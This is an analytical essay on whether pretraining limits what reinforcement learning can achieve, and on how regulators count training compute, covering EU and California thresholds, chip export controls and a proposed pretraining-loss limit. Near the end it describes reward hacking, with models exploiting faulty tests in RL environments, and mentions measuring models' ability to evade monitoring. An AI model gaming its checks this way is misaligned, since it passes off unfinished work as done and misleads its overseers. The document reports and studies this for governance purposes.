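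A developer can trail by many points without being far behind in time. On the longest tasks, K3.1 Pro scored 13.1 and Ergo 20.5, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, from the closed companies' previous generation, scored 7.3 and 5.7. The closed companies improved so quickly on these tasks that a developer one generation behind them scores dozens of points lower.

None of Amazon's 12 tests measures recall of obscure facts, so they don't show whether open models remain further behind on knowledge. Cursor's comparison has some evidence on programming facts, where Kimi K2.5 answered 83.2% of the questions correctly and GPT-5.4 answered 92.5%. That 9-point gap was smaller than the 28-point gap between them on CursorBench. Cursor's training nearly eliminated the CursorBench gap, but the report gives no factual score for Composer 2, so we can't tell whether the gap on facts changed too.

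### Benchmarks that developers can prepare for

Developers can train on tasks similar to those in public benchmarks, which makes a model look stronger than it is on unfamiliar work. On the public benchmark DeepSWE, Kimi K3.1 Pro beat every closed model in Amazon's comparison, but on Amazon's private software tasks it scored 58.6%, nearly 27 points below Claude Opus 5.5. The private tasks may differ from DeepSWE in ways other than familiarity. Amazon's training could also have prepared its own model, Ergo, for them, but that wouldn't explain the gap between Kimi and Claude, since neither comes from Amazon.

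*How far behind are open models?* found the same pattern across 17 benchmarks, with open models about 4–6 months behind closed ones on public benchmarks and 8–10 months behind on private ones. It also found that the overall gap was smallest around the release of R1. The exact figures are out of date, but the lag was nearly twice as long on private benchmarks, which is a reason to treat three months as an optimistic estimate.

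The Composer 2 report gives another example of how a public benchmark can hide differences between models. Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 73.3% on SWE-bench Verified, close to GPT-5's 74.9%, although the two differ much more on broader tests. A developer that catches up on a benchmark like this may still have a weaker underlying model.

### Learning from a stronger model

Distillation is a more serious problem for the ceiling question because it lets a developer benefit from RL that another company ran. Solutions from a stronger model spare the developer the long search for a first success. After fine-tuning on many of these solutions, a weak model may solve similar problems often enough for ordinary RL to improve it further. To outsiders, it then looks as if the weak base caught up through RL.

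If a small base model can learn a skill by distillation, it has enough capacity for that skill, and its ceiling came from being unable to find good solutions. But this doesn't show that RL alone would have found them. Distillation also depends on a stronger model that someone else has already trained, so it is better suited to following the frontier closely than to overtaking it.

A base model can learn from a rival model's reasoning even if its developer doesn't deliberately copy the rival, because web pages now contain a lot of AI-written text and companies often use synthetic text in pretraining. This may have affected Magic's figures. Nemotron's largest advantage was on worked mathematics, which Magic had generated with Kimi K3. Nvidia may have trained its base on similar reasoning from other models, though better mathematical data of any kind could also explain the advantage. If a base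 has learned from another model's reasoning, its apparent response to RL partly reflects that model's training.

Cursor's case has a similar problem. If the Kimi checkpoint had already gone through Moonshot's post-training, Composer inherited whatever the checkpoint had gained from Moonshot's RL. R1-Zero is a cleaner case because its RL started directly from V3's base. Lambert notes that DeepSeek then used R1-Zero to seed reasoning in the full R1, so DeepSeek was at least partly distilling from its own model.

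Distillation within a company has since become common. Lambert describes a 2026 method in which a developer trains separate specialist models with RL, then uses them to teach a single final model. DeepSeek V4 and Nemotron 3 Ultra both use it. The two models have similar losses but very different results, which suggests that we can't tell much about the quality of a developer's RL from its use of this method.

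### A cheap base isn't necessarily a weak one

Better pretraining methods can produce a strong base with little compute, which can make it look as if RL overcame a weak one. Magic's base predicts text as well as DeepSeek's. Magic estimates that its largest run, which cost about $4 million, would have cost more than $100 million with V4-Pro's methods. If Magic released a strong reasoning model, someone looking only at its compute would wrongly conclude that RL had overcome the limit set by pretraining.

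Magic's advantage over V4-Pro in training efficiency varies with the text, from 21-fold on mathematics papers to 48-fold on private code and 120-fold on computer science papers. Magic says it gives low priority to facts about notable people, local news and sports. A developer with little compute can therefore build a strong base model for programming by giving up some general knowledge. Its model could then match those of much richer companies at coding but remain far behind them in general knowledge.

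When a developer with a weaker base model stays behind, the cause may be worse RL rather than the base itself. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed companies could pull ahead by running RL directly on feedback from their users. Moonshot can't collect feedback from people who run its open weights on their own machines. If closed models improve faster for this reason, the gap will widen even if the bases are equally good.

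### What would a clean test look like?

None of these cases is a clean test. R1's base may have been as good as o1's, Composer 1.5 had too little comparison data, Composer 2.5 may have inherited some of Moonshot's RL, and K3 had a better base than its predecessor. But a strong version of the ceiling hypothesis, that a developer using another company's base can't get close to the frontier in any commercially important field, is hard to defend because Composer 2.5 came close in coding, at least on its maker's own test. No case shows a developer with a clearly weaker base taking the overall lead.

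In a small experiment, Cursor continued pretraining Qwen3-Coder-30B with three different amounts of compute, then gave each version the same brief fine-tuning and RL. The versions with lower loss earned higher rewards after a fixed number of RL steps. This supports the chess and mathematics results of Shen and colleagues, but we can't tell whether the weaker versions would eventually have caught up with more steps.

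A clean test would continue RL on each weaker base model until it matched the strongest or stopped improving. Magic has already trained a suitable series of base models, using about 10²¹, 10²², 10²³ and 10²⁴ FLOP. Their losses on private code range from 0.246 down to 0.194. A developer could give all of them the same RL tasks, with no reasoning text from stronger models at any stage of training, and record how much RL each needs to solve half of a private set of problems. It would also need to try several RL methods, because a plateau under one might disappear under another.

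If the 10²³ model needed three times as much RL as the 10²⁴ model, a developer with a weak base could hope to catch up. If it needed a thousand times as much, the soft ceiling would be nearly as restrictive as a hard one. If the weaker model levelled off below the target with every method while the stronger one passed the target, the case for a hard ceiling would be much stronger. The developer should also test recall of obscure facts before and after RL, since the weaker base might catch up completely on programming but hardly at all on obscure facts.

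## Which compute should forecasters and regulators count?

Governments mostly decide which AI models to regulate by the total compute used to train them. This total counts every FLOP equally, whether a developer used it to predict text in pretraining or to generate rollouts in reinforcement learning. How much this matters depends on which version of the ceiling claim is right.

If pretraining sets a hard ceiling, forecasters and regulators should count pretraining compute. RL then affects only how quickly a developer reaches the limit of the base model's coverage, and a regulator could judge a model's potential before RL began. With a soft ceiling, RL compute matters too, and two models with the same total compute can differ greatly. For example, a run with 10²⁵ FLOP of pretraining and 10²⁴ of RL should produce a different model from a run with those figures reversed. If the ceiling applies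 only to facts, which compute to count depends on the risk. Pretraining compute would be a better guide to a model's specialist biological knowledge, and RL compute to its skill at breaking into computer systems.

Most training totals leave out the compute used for inference and experiments. More inference compute can raise a model's score from poor to good without changing its weights, as OpenAI's charts for o1 show. Experiments produce better methods, which let the next model do more with less compute. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Sam McCandlish of Anthropic attributes much of the recent progress to such methods and expects AI to speed up their development further, even if training runs don't grow much. A forecaster who tracks only the largest training runs would miss this progress.

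### Why RL is harder to see from outside

In pretraining, thousands of chips process different parts of the same batch of text. Each computes how its part should change the weights, and the chips must combine their results before the next step. For a model with a trillion weights, at two bytes per weight, that means combining about 2 terabytes of corrections at each of many thousands of steps. Chips that share one copy of the model also exchange intermediate results within each step. Developers therefore pack the chips close together and connect them with very fast links.

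Rollouts need much less communication, because each copy of the model works on its own task and sends back only text. Microsoft AI generated a million rollouts a day. If each had 100,000 tokens of about four bytes, they would total 400 gigabytes a day, or an average of 37 megabits per second, which a home broadband connection could carry. Sending new weights to the sites that generate rollouts takes more bandwidth. A trillion weights at one byte each would take 80 seconds over a 100-gigabit-per-second link, but that is short compared with a 93-minute software engineering rollout.

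The start-up Prime Intellect showed in 2025 that rollouts for training can be collected over the internet. It trained INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion weights, on rollouts from contributors' chips in many places.

Rollouts can also use older or weaker chips. To write one token, a chip has to read all the model's active weights from memory, but it does only about two operations with each. Memory speed therefore often matters more than arithmetic speed. Processing many rollouts together lets the chip use each read of the weights for all of them, but it still has to reread a separate record of earlier tokens for each long rollout. These memory reads are why RL takes up a larger share of chip time than of FLOP.

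The contrast with pretraining has limits. A very large model doesn't fit on one chip, so every copy needs a group of linked chips. Developers usually still update the weights in one place, and a slow site may return rollouts from an outdated version of the model. Pretraining can also be spread across sites, as Google did in 2023 when it trained Gemini Ultra across several data centres.

But the difference matters for anyone who wants to verify training from outside. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would occupy about 32,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 days at 40% of their maximum speed, and a cluster that size is hard to hide. Chips generating rollouts for reinforcement learning do nearly the same work as chips answering customers, so to tell them apart an inspector would have to find out whether the text is then used for training.

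backslashN raises a related problem for proposed international agreements. One of them, Plan A, would allow companies to publish better training methods, on the assumption that inspectors would monitor every cluster large enough to use them. If most of this year's Claude models took less than 10²⁶ FLOP including RL, smaller unmonitored clusters may soon be enough, or may already be. At 10²⁵ FLOP, the same calculation gives only about 3,200 chips.

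### A modest base with heavy RL

Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities, and so to pose systemic risk, if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The model's provider must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. The total is cumulative. Under Recital 111, it covers compute used to improve a model before deployment, such as for pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. RL isn't named, but it clearly has the same purpose, and its rollouts, like synthetic data, are text that a model generates for training.

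California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations. The total includes operations used for "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" by the developer. Companies with models above the threshold must publish information about them and report critical safety incidents to the state. If their annual revenue exceeds $500 million, they must also publish a safety framework.

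Suppose a company pretrains a model with 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, slightly less than DeepSeek-V3 took, then spends 8 × 10²⁴ on RL.

| Way of counting | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only, with a threshold of 10²⁵ (no such rule exists) | 3 × 10²⁴ | Below |
| EU AI Act, all of RL | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | Above, so presumed to pose systemic risk |
| EU AI Act, if generating rollouts didn't count | 9.4 × 10²⁴ | Below |
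| SB 53 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | Below, at 11% of the threshold |

Both laws count RL compute, which a pretraining-only rule would miss. They differ here in the size of their thresholds. The third row assumes that generation takes a fifth of RL's FLOP, as in the chess experiments by Shen and colleagues, and shows that a seemingly minor accounting choice can decide whether the presumption applies.

The result changes again if one company releases the base and another runs the RL. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies a model generally becomes the provider of a new one if the modification takes more than a third of the original's training compute. Here that threshold is 10²⁴ FLOP, and the RL used eight times as much. If the company can't find out or estimate the original's training compute, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk, or a third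 of 10²³ FLOP for other general-purpose models.

California's wording may leave a gap, because a company counts as a frontier developer only if it has itself used, or intends to use, enough compute to pass the threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. If the example were ten times larger, with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP of pretraining and 8 × 10²⁵ of RL, a company that did both would pass. If one company did the pretraining and another did the RL, neither would pass, so on a literal reading neither would be a frontier developer, even though the finished model would be the same.

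Cursor's Composer 2.5 may be a real example of a modest base model with heavy later training. Moonshot's published figures for the base, Kimi K2.5, are 32 billion active weights and about 30 trillion training tokens, which imply nearly 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If that was 15% of Composer's compute, with Cursor's extra training and RL making up the rest, the total was about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The base would be below the EU threshold, and the finished model would be well above it but below California's.

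### Where should the threshold be?

More efficient training methods make any fixed compute threshold less effective, even one that counts RL carefully. According to the figures for DeepSeek's V4 models, pretraining V4-Pro took about 9.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so post-training with less than 3% as much compute would push the total past a threshold of 10²⁵. Magic matched the V4-Pro base model with about a fiftieth of the compute, so it could use dozens of times its pretraining compute on RL before reaching that threshold.

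The EU partly remedies this by letting the Commission designate a model below 10²⁵ FLOP as posing systemic risk, based on other evidence such as benchmark results or the number of users. A provider above the threshold can also argue that its model doesn't pose such a risk. Compute then acts as a first filter, which suits it better than a final judgement because developers can estimate compute before training.

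McCandlish says a compute threshold of 10²⁶ alone can miss capable models, and that it left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, outside regulation. IT之家 reports that Anthropic supported SB 53 with 10²⁶ as a starting point, but has recommended 10²⁵ for large developers since June 2026. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most companies, because Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently and would have more models between the two thresholds.

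David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects that a 10²⁵-FLOP threshold would impose costs on smaller developers and help richer ones. He puts leading models at about 10²⁷ FLOP, 100 times the proposed threshold, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Anthropic's disclosure weakens that comparison, since some of the models below 10²⁶ FLOP advanced the frontier. The concern about cost is more persuasive, but a revenue test like California's can address it by exempting small companies without exempting efficient ones.

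The choice matters outside California too. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares California's law with those of New York and Illinois, which have also enacted rules on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting for frontier models. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) argue that how California implements SB 53 will affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad.

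### What chip controls restrict

US export controls apply to hardware, so they don't distinguish between pretraining and RL FLOPs. But their technical limits can restrict one kind of training more than the other.

The first controls on advanced AI chips, in October 2022, covered chips that combined fast arithmetic with fast links to other chips. Nvidia then made the H800 for China, with arithmetic about as fast as the H100's but links running at 400 gigabytes per second instead of 900. Slow links hinder pretraining more than rollouts. DeepSeek still pretrained V3 on H800s, but it had to design its software around the slow links.

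A year later, the US removed the test for the speed of links between chips and based the controls mainly on arithmetic speed. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had only about 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed but nearly 20% more memory bandwidth, so it is poorly suited to pretraining but well suited to generating rollouts. The US began to require licences for the H20 in April 2025 and has since changed its policy on sales to China more than once. If RL supplies much of a model's capability, the controls should limit memory bandwidth as well as arithmetic speed.

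Chinese companies can also rent chips abroad. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The rule should work best against pretraining, which needs a large block of linked chips from one operator for months. A company generating rollouts for RL could instead rent a modest number of chips from each of many operators. The rule's effect on RL will therefore depend on whether regulators add up a customer's use across sites.

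### A limit on loss instead of compute

Pachocki proposes to measure what pretraining achieves instead of how much compute it takes. Developers would adopt common limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and commit not to cross each limit until they reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Two months earlier, he wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer", as quoted in The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*.

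A loss limit has one clear advantage over a compute threshold. If a developer finds a way to train an equally good base model with a fiftieth of the compute, the FLOP total falls but the model's loss stays the same. Tenobrus, a commentator quoted by Mowshowitz, prefers perplexity to compute for this reason but doubts that perplexity is exactly the right measure.

Larsen and colleagues list four difficulties that Pachocki acknowledges. Companies' figures are hard to compare, a given loss doesn't correspond to any test that would tell a developer what to do, the measure omits progress outside pretraining, and nobody knows how low the loss can go. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily make the figures comparable with a shared test set. They aren't much troubled by the lack of a corresponding test or the unknown minimum loss, which concern when to impose a limit, because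 they think AI development should already slow down.

#### What a loss limit would miss

One of Kaplan's three objections to using loss as a limit is that it leaves out RL, so a loss limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped the more capable o3. According to Faisal, Kaplan's general point is that loss tends to put a lower bound on a model's capabilities but not an upper one. Even the lower bound is loose for finished models. Nvidia's Nemotron has about the same loss on code as DeepSeek's V4-Pro, but it did very badly as a coding agent in Amazon's tests. A low loss is better evidence of what someone could get out of a base model with good post-training than of what a finished model can do.

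The lack of an upper bound on capability is the bigger problem for regulators, because a regulatory limit is supposed to guarantee that models below it aren't too capable. If pretraining sets a hard ceiling, a limit based on pretraining loss could provide that guarantee, provided someone had measured which abilities a given base model can support. If the ceiling is soft, the guarantee would also require a limit on RL.

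Larsen and colleagues think post-training alone may already be enough to turn today's base models into a superhuman AI researcher relatively efficiently. That system could then probably build more capable ones without crossing the loss limit. They still support the proposal because RL can be added to the standard later.

#### How easy is it to game?

Kaplan also argues that a company could easily make its loss look worse without weakening the model. Larsen and colleagues give the example of a model that never writes the letter Z. It could be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite on any text containing a Z, because the loss on a token with zero probability is infinite.

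A much subtler change would be enough. Suppose one token in every 1,000 belongs to an unimportant category, and a company trains its model to give those tokens a probability of one in a million instead of 50%. The loss on each rises by 13.1, so the average loss rises by 0.013. The loss of OpenAI's models fell by only about 0.008 between GPT-4 and o3. A company could hide more than two years of measured progress this way and probably undo the change later with a little fine-tuning.

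Larsen and colleagues propose that auditors read the training code and data, then briefly train the model to see whether hidden abilities appear. They expect this to expose blatant cheating, but some cases would be harder to judge. A company might have a legitimate reason to change its tokenizer or to train on something other than next-token prediction, and either change could make the loss look worse.

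Compute is harder to disguise in this way, because buying and using chips and electricity leaves physical and financial records. But an auditor would need access to the company under either system, at least to establish how much RL a model received.

#### Progress that builds up behind the limit

A loss limit wouldn't stop research into better pretraining. Larsen and colleagues warn that companies would accumulate methods they weren't yet allowed to use, and that progress could jump back towards its old trend if someone leaked or stole those methods or a company broke the agreement. They would strongly prefer a version of the agreement that also restricted research on pretraining methods. Compute for experiments matters here because a regulator who counted only final runs wouldn't see the backlog of unused methods growing.

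Other ways to slow AI down have the same weakness. Companies that moved chips away from research, for example, could later move them back. Larsen and colleagues argue that a delay is still worth having unless the faster progress afterwards does more harm than the extra time does good.

#### METR's view and Kaplan's alternative

In a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, METR's Ajeya Cotra calls perplexity a natural measure to track, and to build limits around, in many possible schemes for pacing AI. METR's research also gives reasons for caution. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham describe what further data they would need to interpret the recent fall in OpenAI's loss. Kinniment and colleagues suggest that models differ in how well they use extra output tokens, which would also explain why loss alone isn't enough. According to Techkoll, METR describes their note as less thoroughly reviewed than its usual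 reports.

Kaplan would keep publishing loss but add three measurements: a finished model's general capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Auditors working inside the companies would check the figures for models that outsiders can't use. Kaplan links this to a proposal from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that companies wait a set number of days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for AI research.

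These measurements would register gains from RL, longer reasoning and better methods, whichever kind of compute produced them. However, they come later than pretraining loss. A company can forecast that loss beforehand and track it throughout pretraining, but it can't test the finished model until RL is over. Lorica would give AI's share of model development and the quality of monitoring at least as much attention as the usual performance measures.

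### What is at stake for alignment

Kaplan's remaining objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards RL, which may be more likely to produce models that act against human intentions. RL rewards any output that passes the check, so if a coding task has faulty tests, a model can earn the reward by exploiting them, and training makes that behaviour more likely. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026) reports that Anthropic has thousands of RL environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

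If RL supplies most of a model's capability, a limit on pretraining could increase the risk. Companies would reach similar abilities with smaller bases and more RL, while the official measure barely changed. The extra RL would also need more environments, each of which could contain a flaw. Larsen and colleagues expect the benefit of having any shared standard to outweigh this added risk. But they don't estimate how far companies would shift towards RL, and Kaplan has published no figure for how much more dangerous the shift would be.

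If pretraining supplies most of a reasoning model's ability, pretraining loss would give an early warning. A company would see an unusually low loss before RL had taught the model to act on its own for hours at a time, and could improve its monitoring in the meantime. Pachocki's limits would then apply at the best moment, before the dangerous abilities appeared.

A soft ceiling would give a loss limit some value in both respects. The limit would make further progress harder without stopping it. The delay would be long if RL on a fixed base takes a lot of compute, and short if better RL methods arrive quickly. But developers would spend that time doing more RL, the training that worries Kaplan. A loss limit is therefore safer when regulators also count RL compute, including rollouts, and when auditors can inspect the environments that produce the rewards.
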